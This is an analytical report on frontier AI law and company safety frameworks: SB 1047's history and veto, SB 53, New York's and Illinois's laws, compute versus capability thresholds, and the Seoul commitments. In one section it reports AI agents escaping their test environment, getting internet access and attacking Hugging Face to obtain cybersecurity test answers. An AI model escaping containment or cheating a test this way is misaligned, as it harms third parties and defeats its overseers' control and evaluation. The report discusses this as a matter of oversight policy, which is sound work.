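| (G) | Describe how the developer will implement the required safeguards | Protections |
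| (H) | Describe when the developer would carry out a full shutdown | Response |
| (I) | Describe how the developer may change the protocol | Accountability |

None of the nine items matches METR's "limits", the dangerous abilities that a developer names in advance. The bill instead set one legal limit for all developers, an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Developers would probably have used capability thresholds to judge whether a model had reached it, but the bill did not require them to. Developers could not choose their own limit under this standard, but it is much harder to test a model against.

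The bill was also less strict about pausing than METR's proposal. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk or using it internally for ordinary work. But the prohibition exempted training and reasonable evaluation, so it did not by itself require a developer to stop training. The developer still had to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model.

### Duties beyond the frameworks

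The bill tied the protocol to reasonable care, the standard that courts use in negligence cases. A court would have considered the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers with comparably powerful models. Each company's framework could therefore have become evidence in a case against a competitor. This would have given a company with a thin framework a stronger reason to improve it than readers' criticism alone could.

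The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the model's training and the operation of every copy and derivative they controlled. The requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

From January 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The developer would have had to publish the audit report and the protocol, removing only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. California's Attorney General could have requested both documents in full. The developer would also have had to send the Attorney General an annual compliance statement signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

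If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million minimum, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. Even before any harm occurred, the Attorney General could ask a court to order a developer to comply.

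The whistleblower protections covered employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who told the state that a developer was breaking the rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk, even if the model was too small for the bill's other duties. The bill also required developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. In June 2024, shortly after workers at Google and OpenAI published a letter about whistleblower protections, a committee recommended expanding those in the bill, and legislators later did so, LAist reported.

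### How the bill changed between March and August

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyses the version of 20 March 2024, which gave the state more control.

| Subject | March 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above a compute threshold, or similar in performance to such a model | Above a compute threshold and a cost of $100 million |
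| Main test | Can the developer rule out a "hazardous capability"? | Does the model pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm? |
| Models the developer judged safe | Exempt from most duties | No exemption |
| Starting to train | Forbidden while an unreasonable risk remained | Allowed once the protocol and other safeguards were in place |
| Official guidance | Developers must implement it | Developers must consider it |
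| State body | New Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency, with a new board |
| The protocol | Sent to the division | Published with redactions |
| Audits | As appropriate | Every year, by a third party |
| False safety certificate | Perjury | No reference to perjury |
| Prices | Public price lists for models and computing | Dropped |

The bill's March text was closer to the frameworks in one respect, because it in effect included a capability threshold. It defined a hazardous capability as an ability that made one of the listed harms significantly easier to cause, and it exempted developers from most of the remaining duties if they could rule out such a capability before training.

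In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) proposed to remove that exemption and require audits starting in 2028. At that stage, a protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk. In August, legislators replaced this standard with reasonable care, which requires a developer to take the precautions a careful developer would take, and moved the start of the audits to 2026.

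### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic contributed directly to the August changes. In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators adopted the amendments it listed. It used its Responsible Scaling Policy to argue both for the bill and against parts of it.

Anthropic described the protocol as similar in spirit to its own policy and to the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. It had applied its policy to two major product launches and found the policy effective and the burden reasonable for a company that could afford to train a covered model. It therefore agreed that every frontier developer should have such a plan and be honest about how it worked.

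But Anthropic also used its experience to argue against letting the state decide what the plan should contain. Its own policy was less than a year old. The company's leaders had spent months drafting it, yet they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a launch. Anthropic called such policies "wet clay" and warned that detailed rules could lock the industry into poor practices.

Anthropic proposed that the state require companies to publish a protocol, let them decide its contents, and penalise them only for failing to publish or follow it, for false statements about it, or for imminent catastrophic risks. It also proposed that a developer share liability if a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic already had a policy, so it would have found such a law easy to follow, while competitors without a policy would have had to catch up. This gave Anthropic a commercial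 reason to favour the law, though that reason is compatible with the safety reasons it gave.

Legislators gave Anthropic much of what it wanted. They removed the Frontier Model Division, the price lists and the perjury clause. They also limited most penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat and made the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care. But they kept the identity checks on cloud customers, whistleblower rights for contractors, and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days.

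On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It listed the mandatory protocol first among the benefits because some companies still had no such policy, others had been vague, and nothing prevented any of them from misleading the public about their tests. It still worried that the state could go to court before any harm occurred and that audits might not focus on safety.

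### OpenAI, Google, Meta and the trade associations

OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener, also dated 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the United States needed a clear federal framework to stay ahead of rivals such as China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). As evidence of federal progress, OpenAI pointed to the voluntary commitments it and other labs had made to the White House in July 2023, Biden's executive order, and several international agreements.

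Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Google had published a framework by then, but Meta had not. Before the Assembly vote, industry groups made a case similar to OpenAI's. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), issued with other organisations, urged legislators to support a national approach instead. The Chamber said many of its members had made the White House commitments for this reason.

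The statement is an unusually clear case of an industry using voluntary measures as a reason not to pass a law. It is weaker evidence that companies wrote their frameworks to prevent one, because it comes from trade associations and is about the White House commitments, which did not require a framework. It also shows only how the industry used those commitments in 2024, and that may have little to do with why companies made them a year earlier.

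### Whether the bill only codified existing promises

Senator Scott Wiener argued that the industry had already accepted the substance of the bill. After the Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 9, he called it a light-touch measure that "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made", according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from his office. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had similarly described the required risk assessments as broadly in line with procedures that developers "already claim to implement". When OpenAI objected to the bill, Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any of its provisions.

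The argument is sound for the protocol itself, since four companies had published something similar and sixteen had promised in Seoul to do so. But a company can accept a practice and still object to the state enforcing it. Under a voluntary framework, a company that finds a test useless can replace it and explain why. Under SB 1047, it could also have changed its protocol, but it might have had to defend the change to an auditor, the Attorney General or a court. Anthropic raised this kind of objection to prescriptive enforcement, and pointing to its existing policy does not answer it.

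The bill also included duties that no company had volunteered for. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the American think tank CSIS, calls the shutdown requirement one of the most controversial provisions. It also notes that the EU's legislators never considered mandatory shutdown powers or duties for companies that supply computing. The bill's threshold for harm, $500 million, was also far lower than the companies' own. Anthropic and OpenAI had both written about catastrophes costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

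Supporters and critics could both cite the companies' mixed record on their promises to the White House. If companies had not fully kept them, Wiener had a good reason to make such promises enforceable. But the law would then also have been more demanding in practice than the word "codifies" suggests.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". In his veto message, quoted by CSIS, he wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. Eight California members of Congress had earlier urged him to reject the bill, calling the concerns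 behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local.

Newsom's objection about size has some merit, since a model's cost is an imperfect guide to what it can do. The frameworks avoid this problem by relying on tests for dangerous abilities, but a company still has to decide which models to test. His objection would also apply to a law with a wider scope unless that law covered every developer, and opponents of the bill feared that outcome most.

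Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from his office, he argued that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". But he said the debate had succeeded in forcing the major labs to be specific about the protections they could offer through policy and oversight.

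### Did the bill change any framework in 2024?

Wiener's claim fits Anthropic's letters better than it fits the frameworks. Developers published three frameworks or major revisions while the legislature was considering the bill or soon after the veto.

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, when the latest version of SB 1047 was the March text or something close to it. A developer that expected to comply with that version would have had reason to specify its safeguards in advance, but Google DeepMind left itself free to choose them case by case. Magic may have known about the bill when it published its policy in July, but the Seoul commitments of May explain the date equally well.

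Anthropic's October 2024 revision of its safety policy is the best candidate for a framework influenced by SB 1047. It appeared about two weeks after the veto, so Anthropic must have done much of the drafting while the bill could still become law. Anthropic promised to commission a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. SB 1047 would have required an annual third-party audit of compliance, and Anthropic had written to Newsom in August about how such audits might work.

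Anthropic's commitment to annual reviews does resemble the bill's version, but METR had also recommended ways for outsiders to check that a developer was following its policy. Anthropic's version was also narrower than the bill's because it covered the company's own procedures, not a legal duty of care. Anthropic kept the commitment in its policy when no law required it. The bill may have contributed to Anthropic's decision to include annual reviews, but there is no good evidence that Anthropic would have left them out otherwise.

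OpenAI did not revise its framework between December 2023 and April 2025, although SB 1047 would have required the company to have a far more detailed protocol before training its next covered model. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published no framework until more than four months after the veto. They may have been preparing frameworks privately in case the bill passed, but the prospect of a law was not enough to make them publish.

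The frameworks' influence on the bill is much easier to document than the reverse. ARC helped shape the outline, legislators built the bill around a document like the ones companies already had, and Anthropic drew on its experience running such a policy to obtain amendments.

### SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended greater transparency, third-party evaluations and whistleblower protections. Wiener used these recommendations in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the law was the first by a state designed to address catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

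SB 53 kept the published document, now called a frontier AI framework, but removed most of the state's influence over its contents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its final analysis that the law "does not prescribe any particular standards". A large developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, follow its framework, and make no misleading statements about its compliance. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

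The new law resembles the frameworks more than SB 1047 did in that it requires developers to describe the capability thresholds they use. A committee added thresholds to the bill in July 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The statute now includes METR's "limits", although each company still chooses its own.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and closely aligned the act with California's, according to IAPP. Illinois approved its own law, SB 315, in 2026. The table uses CSIS's comparison of the four texts.

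| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Third-party audit or evaluation | Required | Developer discloses whether it uses one | Developer discloses whether it uses one | Required |
| Full shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
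| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Duties for computing providers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion |

Industry opposition explains some of the cuts to SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying had weakened the bill, which lost safety and liability provisions. Mandatory audits were added in July 2025 but removed before the final text. New York's legislators dropped the same requirement after fierce opposition, while Illinois legislators kept it.

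SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is the one Anthropic requested for SB 1047 in July 2024. SB 53 as a whole is also close to the transparency part of Anthropic's proposal. But Anthropic warned Newsom in August 2024 that transparency alone might let companies declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. It also wanted a stronger incentive, such as liability for catastrophes. SB 53 fines companies that break their own commitments, but the fines don't stop them from making weak ones.

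Both sides now described the law as codification. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. That description was much more accurate than it had been for SB 1047, because SB 53 left out the audits, the shutdown capability and the duty of care.

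### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first allegation of a breach came within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project said this rating should have triggered protections against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI disputed the allegation.

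The dispute illustrates how the law can discourage specific promises. A company must follow its framework, so a specific promise creates more legal risk than an ambiguous one. The company can reduce that risk by complying carefully, but also by making its next framework vaguer.

A much more serious case came in the summer, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their controlled environment, gained internet access and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible Assembly committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

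Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and he has a reasonable case based on its text. The bill defined safety incidents to include a covered model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, and the critical failure of technical controls. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report such an incident to the Attorney General. However, an incident counted only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that an attack on one technology company did not increase that risk, though the state could have answered that agents able to escape and organise such an attack might also attack critical infrastructure.

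OpenAI's framework had more effect than the law in this period. Less than a month after details of the attack emerged, the company announced that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical cybersecurity threshold and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

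*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the general design of SB 53. Legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence supporting it, and the government checks their claims. By the time the report was published, the law had already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

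But the checking is less developed. Ziosi et al. want California to build its capacity for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also regard the level of detail in companies' frameworks as an open question, which California's early decisions will do much to settle. In the first year, the public learned about the most serious known incident because OpenAI chose to disclose it, although the reporting duty was meant to end reliance on voluntary disclosure.

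On 18 November 2026, Newsom's administration published recommendations that would restore two of the main provisions missing from SB 53. Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and maintain verified procedures for shutting models down. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes that the state, instead of the companies, should set the baseline safety standards. This goes further than SB 1047, which would have let each developer write its own protocol within a general duty of care.

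## Compute thresholds in law and capability thresholds in frameworks

Most laws on frontier AI use training compute to decide which models they cover, while most developers' frameworks use capabilities, meaning what a model can do in tests, to decide which safeguards it needs.

### Why lawmakers and developers chose differently

SB 1047 would have required a safety protocol before training began, and Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training they were still planning. Test results could not have triggered either duty, because the model would not exist yet. Developers can forecast a model's capabilities, and Anthropic promised to do so before each training run, but it described these forecasts as "not hard commitments".

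Training compute depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of training data, both of which the developer chooses in advance. An official can also check the figure against computing bills or data-centre records without knowing anything about biology or hacking.

But compute is a poor guide to danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk, and compute as a more distant one. More computation usually produces a more capable model, and a more capable model can usually do more harm, but both rules have many exceptions. The paper therefore advises against basing high-stakes decisions, such as whether a model's risk is acceptable, directly on compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses using compute as an "initial filter" to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

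Developers had a different decision to make. Anthropic already knew it would train very large models, but it had to determine when a model required tighter security or was too dangerous to release. Compute is little help with that. Two models trained with the same compute may differ greatly in how accurately they answer questions about pathogens, and a model that can help make weapons needs different safeguards from one that can copy itself.

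Capability thresholds also suit developers' interests, because the developer runs the tests and judges whether its model has reached the threshold. With a compute threshold such as 10^26 operations, anyone who has the training compute figures can tell whether a model has passed it.

### The legal figures

The table gives the main compute thresholds and the conditions attached to them.

| Rule | Training compute | Other conditions |
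|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences | Interim figures, until the Commerce Department set its own |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 for a model with systemic risk | The AI Office can designate a smaller model or grant a waiver |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | More than 10^26, or at least 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune a covered model | Cost above $100 million, or above $10 million for fine-tuning |
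| SB 53, California, 2025 | 10^26 | Stricter duties if the developer's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended in 2026 | More than 10^26 | Same revenue condition; universities doing academic research are exempt |

Biden's order also uses the 10^26 figure in a rule for American cloud companies, which were to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. Until the Commerce Department decided which models these were, the rule covered models that exceeded that figure and were trained on a computing cluster above a minimum size.

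According to CSIS, the American threshold became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who were working on their own rules at about the same time. They set their threshold at a tenth of the American one and attached heavier duties to it. The EU also has a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations, above which developers of general-purpose models must meet basic documentation and copyright duties.

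Some of the added conditions greatly narrow a law's reach. In SB 1047, the California Legislature based the $100 million condition on average cloud prices at the start of training, as reasonably assessed by the developer. The dollar figure would have risen each year with inflation. If computing became cheaper, a model would have needed more of it to meet the condition. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the cost condition.

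SB 53 has no cost condition. Kodama and Chen explain that it covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model at this scale. Only developers above the revenue threshold must publish a framework, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could train one of the world's largest models without publishing a framework, although it would still have to report serious incidents.

New York's amended law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It does not cover companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

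In September 2024, the US Commerce Department found that virtually no model in use exceeded 10^26 operations. According to CSIS, by May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above that level (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These are outside estimates, and the top group includes nothing from Anthropic or Google, so the true number may well be higher. A regulator who can see a company's records can easily check compute, but the public has to rely on estimates.

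### A worked example

A common estimate of training compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, typically words or parts of words. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more.

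A model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens therefore uses about:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This is nearly four times the EU threshold but only 38% of the American one. The model would pass the EU threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through training. To reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations, the developer would need to train it on about 41 trillion tokens or use a larger model.

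The developer can do this calculation before buying any computing time. It would then know that releasing the model in the EU would trigger the duties for models with systemic risk, and that the model was too small for SB 1047 or SB 53. But the calculation would be the same whether the training text was mostly novels or mostly virology papers.

### Effective compute and testing intervals

Developers also used compute in their early frameworks to schedule tests for dangerous capabilities. They measured "effective compute", which Anthropic defined as roughly the compute that would have been needed to train a model without improvements in training techniques.

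Suppose a developer finds a training method that reaches the same performance with half the compute, then uses that method to train its next model with twice as much compute as the last. Actual compute has doubled, but effective compute has quadrupled.

Effective compute is harder to measure than the number of operations. Anthropic proposed to track it through the model's performance, for example by how well the model predicts unseen text. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, combined model size, amount of data, algorithmic progress and compute into one figure using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs. Google estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the common practice of increasing model size and data in equal proportion, which would make the model about 2.45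 times as large, the square root of six.

The three companies chose different intervals:

| Framework | Growth in effective compute that triggers tests | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | Every three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2 times | A major algorithmic breakthrough, or any other need to catch a non-trivial change in capability |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | Every three months of fine-tuning |

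The EU and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten. If effective compute grew by that much, OpenAI's rule would trigger three rounds of tests, while Anthropic's and Google's would each trigger one. Anthropic committed to its schedule, but Google said only that it was "aiming" to follow its own.

The intervals between tests also determined how early a test had to give warning. Anthropic aimed for tests that would catch any model within a factor of six, in effective compute, of the level it considered dangerous. A model that narrowly missed triggering a warning could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be below that level. Google also wanted its tests to give warning at least a factor of six below a critical level, but it planned to wait for sixfold growth between tests, so it had no spare margin unless the warning came earlier.

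Developers included the three-month rules because fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model between large training runs. They therefore understood in 2023 that even effective compute would not capture every gain in ability.

Fixed compute intervals have since become less important. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It reassesses the model if a later version has improved enough to undermine Google's reasons for considering it acceptably safe. To detect such improvements, Google looks at the model's size and origins, the kinds of data it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks.

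Effective compute would be a difficult basis for a law. It accounts for better algorithms, but the result depends on which older methods the developer compares them with and how it measures performance, so an official could not check it from the developer's computing invoices.

### Criticisms of compute thresholds

The most common objection to compute thresholds is that training methods keep improving. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given level of ability, a developer can match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 5 × 10^25, and so stay below the American threshold. After four such halvings, the developer would need about 6 × 10^24 operations, below even the EU's threshold.

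DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, made lawmakers take this problem more seriously. It reportedly cost only $6 million, though CSIS notes that the full cost of the work behind it seems to have been much higher. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered models made with at least $5 million of computing through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Legislators later removed this clause. CSIS points out that a rule about distillation would miss other techniques that could also produce small but powerful models.

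A Michigan bill, still at an earlier stage, instead covers a model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer spent more than $100 million on computing for its models in the previous 12 months. This might include a model whose cheap final training run followed many expensive experiments.

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that leading developers apply better methods to larger models too. The most capable models, which are the most likely to show new dangers first, should therefore still be among the largest. This is a good argument for using compute to spot new dangers, but it is much weaker once a dangerous ability is known and models trained with less compute begin to acquire it. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but they would then regulate many more harmless models.

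Some of the computation that makes a model dangerous may also come after its main training run. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a model as ASL-3 if further work costing less than 1% as much as its training could give it one of the listed dangerous abilities. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used 3 × 10^25 operations, 30% of the main threshold. Fine-tuning the 405-billion-parameter model above that much would take about 12 trillion tokens, nearly as much text as its original training. The bill partly addressed this by making the original developer responsible for lightly modified copies. But if the original model was below the main threshold, a small amount of fine-tuning could make it dangerous without bringing it under the bill.

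Computation used while a model is running is even harder to count. A model can get better results by reasoning at length before it answers, or by making many attempts at a problem and keeping the best, without any increase in its training compute. Capability tests can account for this improvement, unlike laws based only on training compute. Google, for example, now tries to give models suitable tools and extra computation during tests.

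Compute thresholds also miss small specialised models, a gap Governor Newsom cited when he vetoed SB 1047. The executive order partly addressed this with a lower threshold for biological data, since a model trained mainly on DNA or protein sequences could be dangerous at a thousandth of the general threshold. SB 1047 had no equivalent, and neither do SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The EU can designate a smaller model directly. California legislators considered a weaker power for SB 53 but dropped it. The attorney general would have reported on risks from smaller developers but could not have brought them under the law without new legislation.

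In April 2026, the federal government responded to a model's capability rather than its training compute. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself. The White House then briefly explored reviewing the most capable models before release, according to CSIS. A compute threshold could have alerted officials that a very large model was coming, but not that it would be so good at finding vulnerabilities.

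### Criticisms of capability thresholds

Capability thresholds avoid many of these problems but are often vague. Passages that METR collected describe a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make weapons, and one that gives an expert "meaningful uplift". Two careful testers could disagree about whether a model's help is significant. OpenAI called its 2023 risk levels "speculative", and Google acknowledged in 2026 that its assessments often involve some subjective judgement.

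Developers can make a threshold more precise by tying it to a test score. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to test for early signs of autonomous replication with a set of tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours. A model would pass a task by succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and would reach the warning level by passing at least half of the tasks. Two testers should get similar results, but the tasks may be a poor measure of the danger. Anthropic listed only five examples and expected to change them substantially.

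Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds, arguing that they allow flexibility while the science is young. This is reasonable, since a precise score on a bad test is not much use. But flexible thresholds also make it hard for outsiders to tell when a company has broken a promise.

A more basic problem is that tests can miss abilities. A model may refuse a dangerous request that it could carry out, or fail a task that it could complete with better instructions. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could establish a true upper limit on what a model can do. OpenAI gave a hypothetical example in which its staff discover a much more effective way to prompt models and have to raise their forecast of cyber risk.

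Developers can reduce this risk by testing versions of a model that do not refuse, and by setting warning levels well below the dangerous ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and EU law, treats a single round of testing as showing the least a model can do. It also reports that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because the company could not rule this out. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but if a company cannot rule out a dangerous ability in any of its new models, the threshold no longer helps it tell them apart.

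Anthropic seems to have run into a similar difficulty. After more than two years of using its policy, it had become less certain how to tell when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*, an article on the policy's February 2026 revision. The revision introduced reports every three to six months on the models' capabilities, the possible threats and Anthropic's safeguards. Outside experts review these reports under certain conditions. The July 2026 version gives the reports and a safety roadmap their own chapters and puts the notes on AI safety levels in an appendix.

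Capability thresholds can also discourage developers from finding that a model has crossed one, because they may then have to delay a release or pay for much better security. A company can avoid such a finding without lying, for example by testing less thoroughly or interpreting a borderline result generously. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to decide that a test its model had passed was too cautious, write a new one and continue training. Google's current framework similarly allows it to move a warning level if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. Both rules are reasonable, since early tests will often be wrong, but a company under commercial pressure could also use them to avoid a threshold's requirements.

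Independent testing is the obvious safeguard against a company's incentive not to find that its models have crossed a threshold. OpenAI promised in 2023 that qualified third parties would audit its evaluations, but its own advisory group would decide how often. Companies sometimes resist the incentive, as OpenAI did when it treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. But crossings that a company failed to look for would not appear in the public record.

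### Did the legal thresholds affect the frameworks?

The legal thresholds had no visible effect on those in the frameworks of 2023 and 2024. Anthropic chose its fourfold interval before the executive order. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published after it, but they also measured growth from their own earlier tests rather than from a fixed number of operations. Under all three frameworks, a model that grew from 9 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 operations would have crossed the American legal threshold, but if training methods had not changed, this growth alone would not have triggered a test.

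Later documents use the legal figures mainly where companies describe how they comply with the law. OpenAI's governance framework covers the models subject to SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk rules. It defines severe harm partly by California's figures instead of the much higher dollar figure in OpenAI's 2023 framework. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework, which it still uses, does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds. Google likewise defines a frontier model by its abilities relative to Google's other models.

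Capability thresholds have influenced the law more than compute thresholds have influenced the frameworks, since SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both call for developers to set capability thresholds. Lawmakers select those developers largely by compute, which is close to the division of labour that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommended in 2024.

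## The Seoul commitments and the deadline of the Paris summit

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish a framework for severe AI risks before the next summit, in France. That summit opened on 10 February 2025, and six companies released their first framework from 3 to 10 February. The promise clearly affected when frameworks appeared, but its effect on their content varied much more.

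### What the companies promised

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) of the United Arab Emirates, xAI and Zhipu AI. Magic, MiniMax, NVIDIA and 01.AI joined later. The British government last added names to its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

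The UK and Republic of Korea governments arranged the promises under three outcomes.

- **Managing risk.** Each company assesses its most advanced models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explains how it chose them, and gives specific examples. It also describes its safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights.
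- **Accountability.** The company assigns roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep these promises.
- **Transparency.** The company reports publicly on how it is carrying them out, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It also explains what part outsiders play, if any.

The strictest promise, under the first outcome, is that a company will continue to develop or deploy a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can keep the risk below those thresholds, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

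The commitments left the companies a lot of freedom, and the phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the text. Companies could base thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which a model is used, and they could change their approach later if they publicly explained why. But the text specifies that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which rules out thresholds too vague to test.

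Most of these ideas came from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had thresholds, matching safeguards and conditions for holding a model back. The British government expected new frameworks only from companies that had "not done so already", according to its press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. At the summit, the other signatories were therefore asked to adopt a design that these three companies were already using. The companies also affirmed eight general practices that closely follow the White House commitments of 2023.

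### Who published, and when

The table combines the release dates with the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An asterisk marks the four companies that signed later.

| Signatory | First framework for severe risks | Position at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Revised in October 2024 |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Not yet revised |
| Google | 17 May 2024 | Revised on 4 February 2025 |
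| Magic* | July 2024 | Already published |
| Naver | 2024 | Already published |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | On time |
| G42 | Early February 2025 | On time |
| Cohere | Early February 2025 | On time |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | On time |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | On time |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 | Draft only; final version on 20 August 2025 |
| NVIDIA* | By March 2025 | Exact date unclear |
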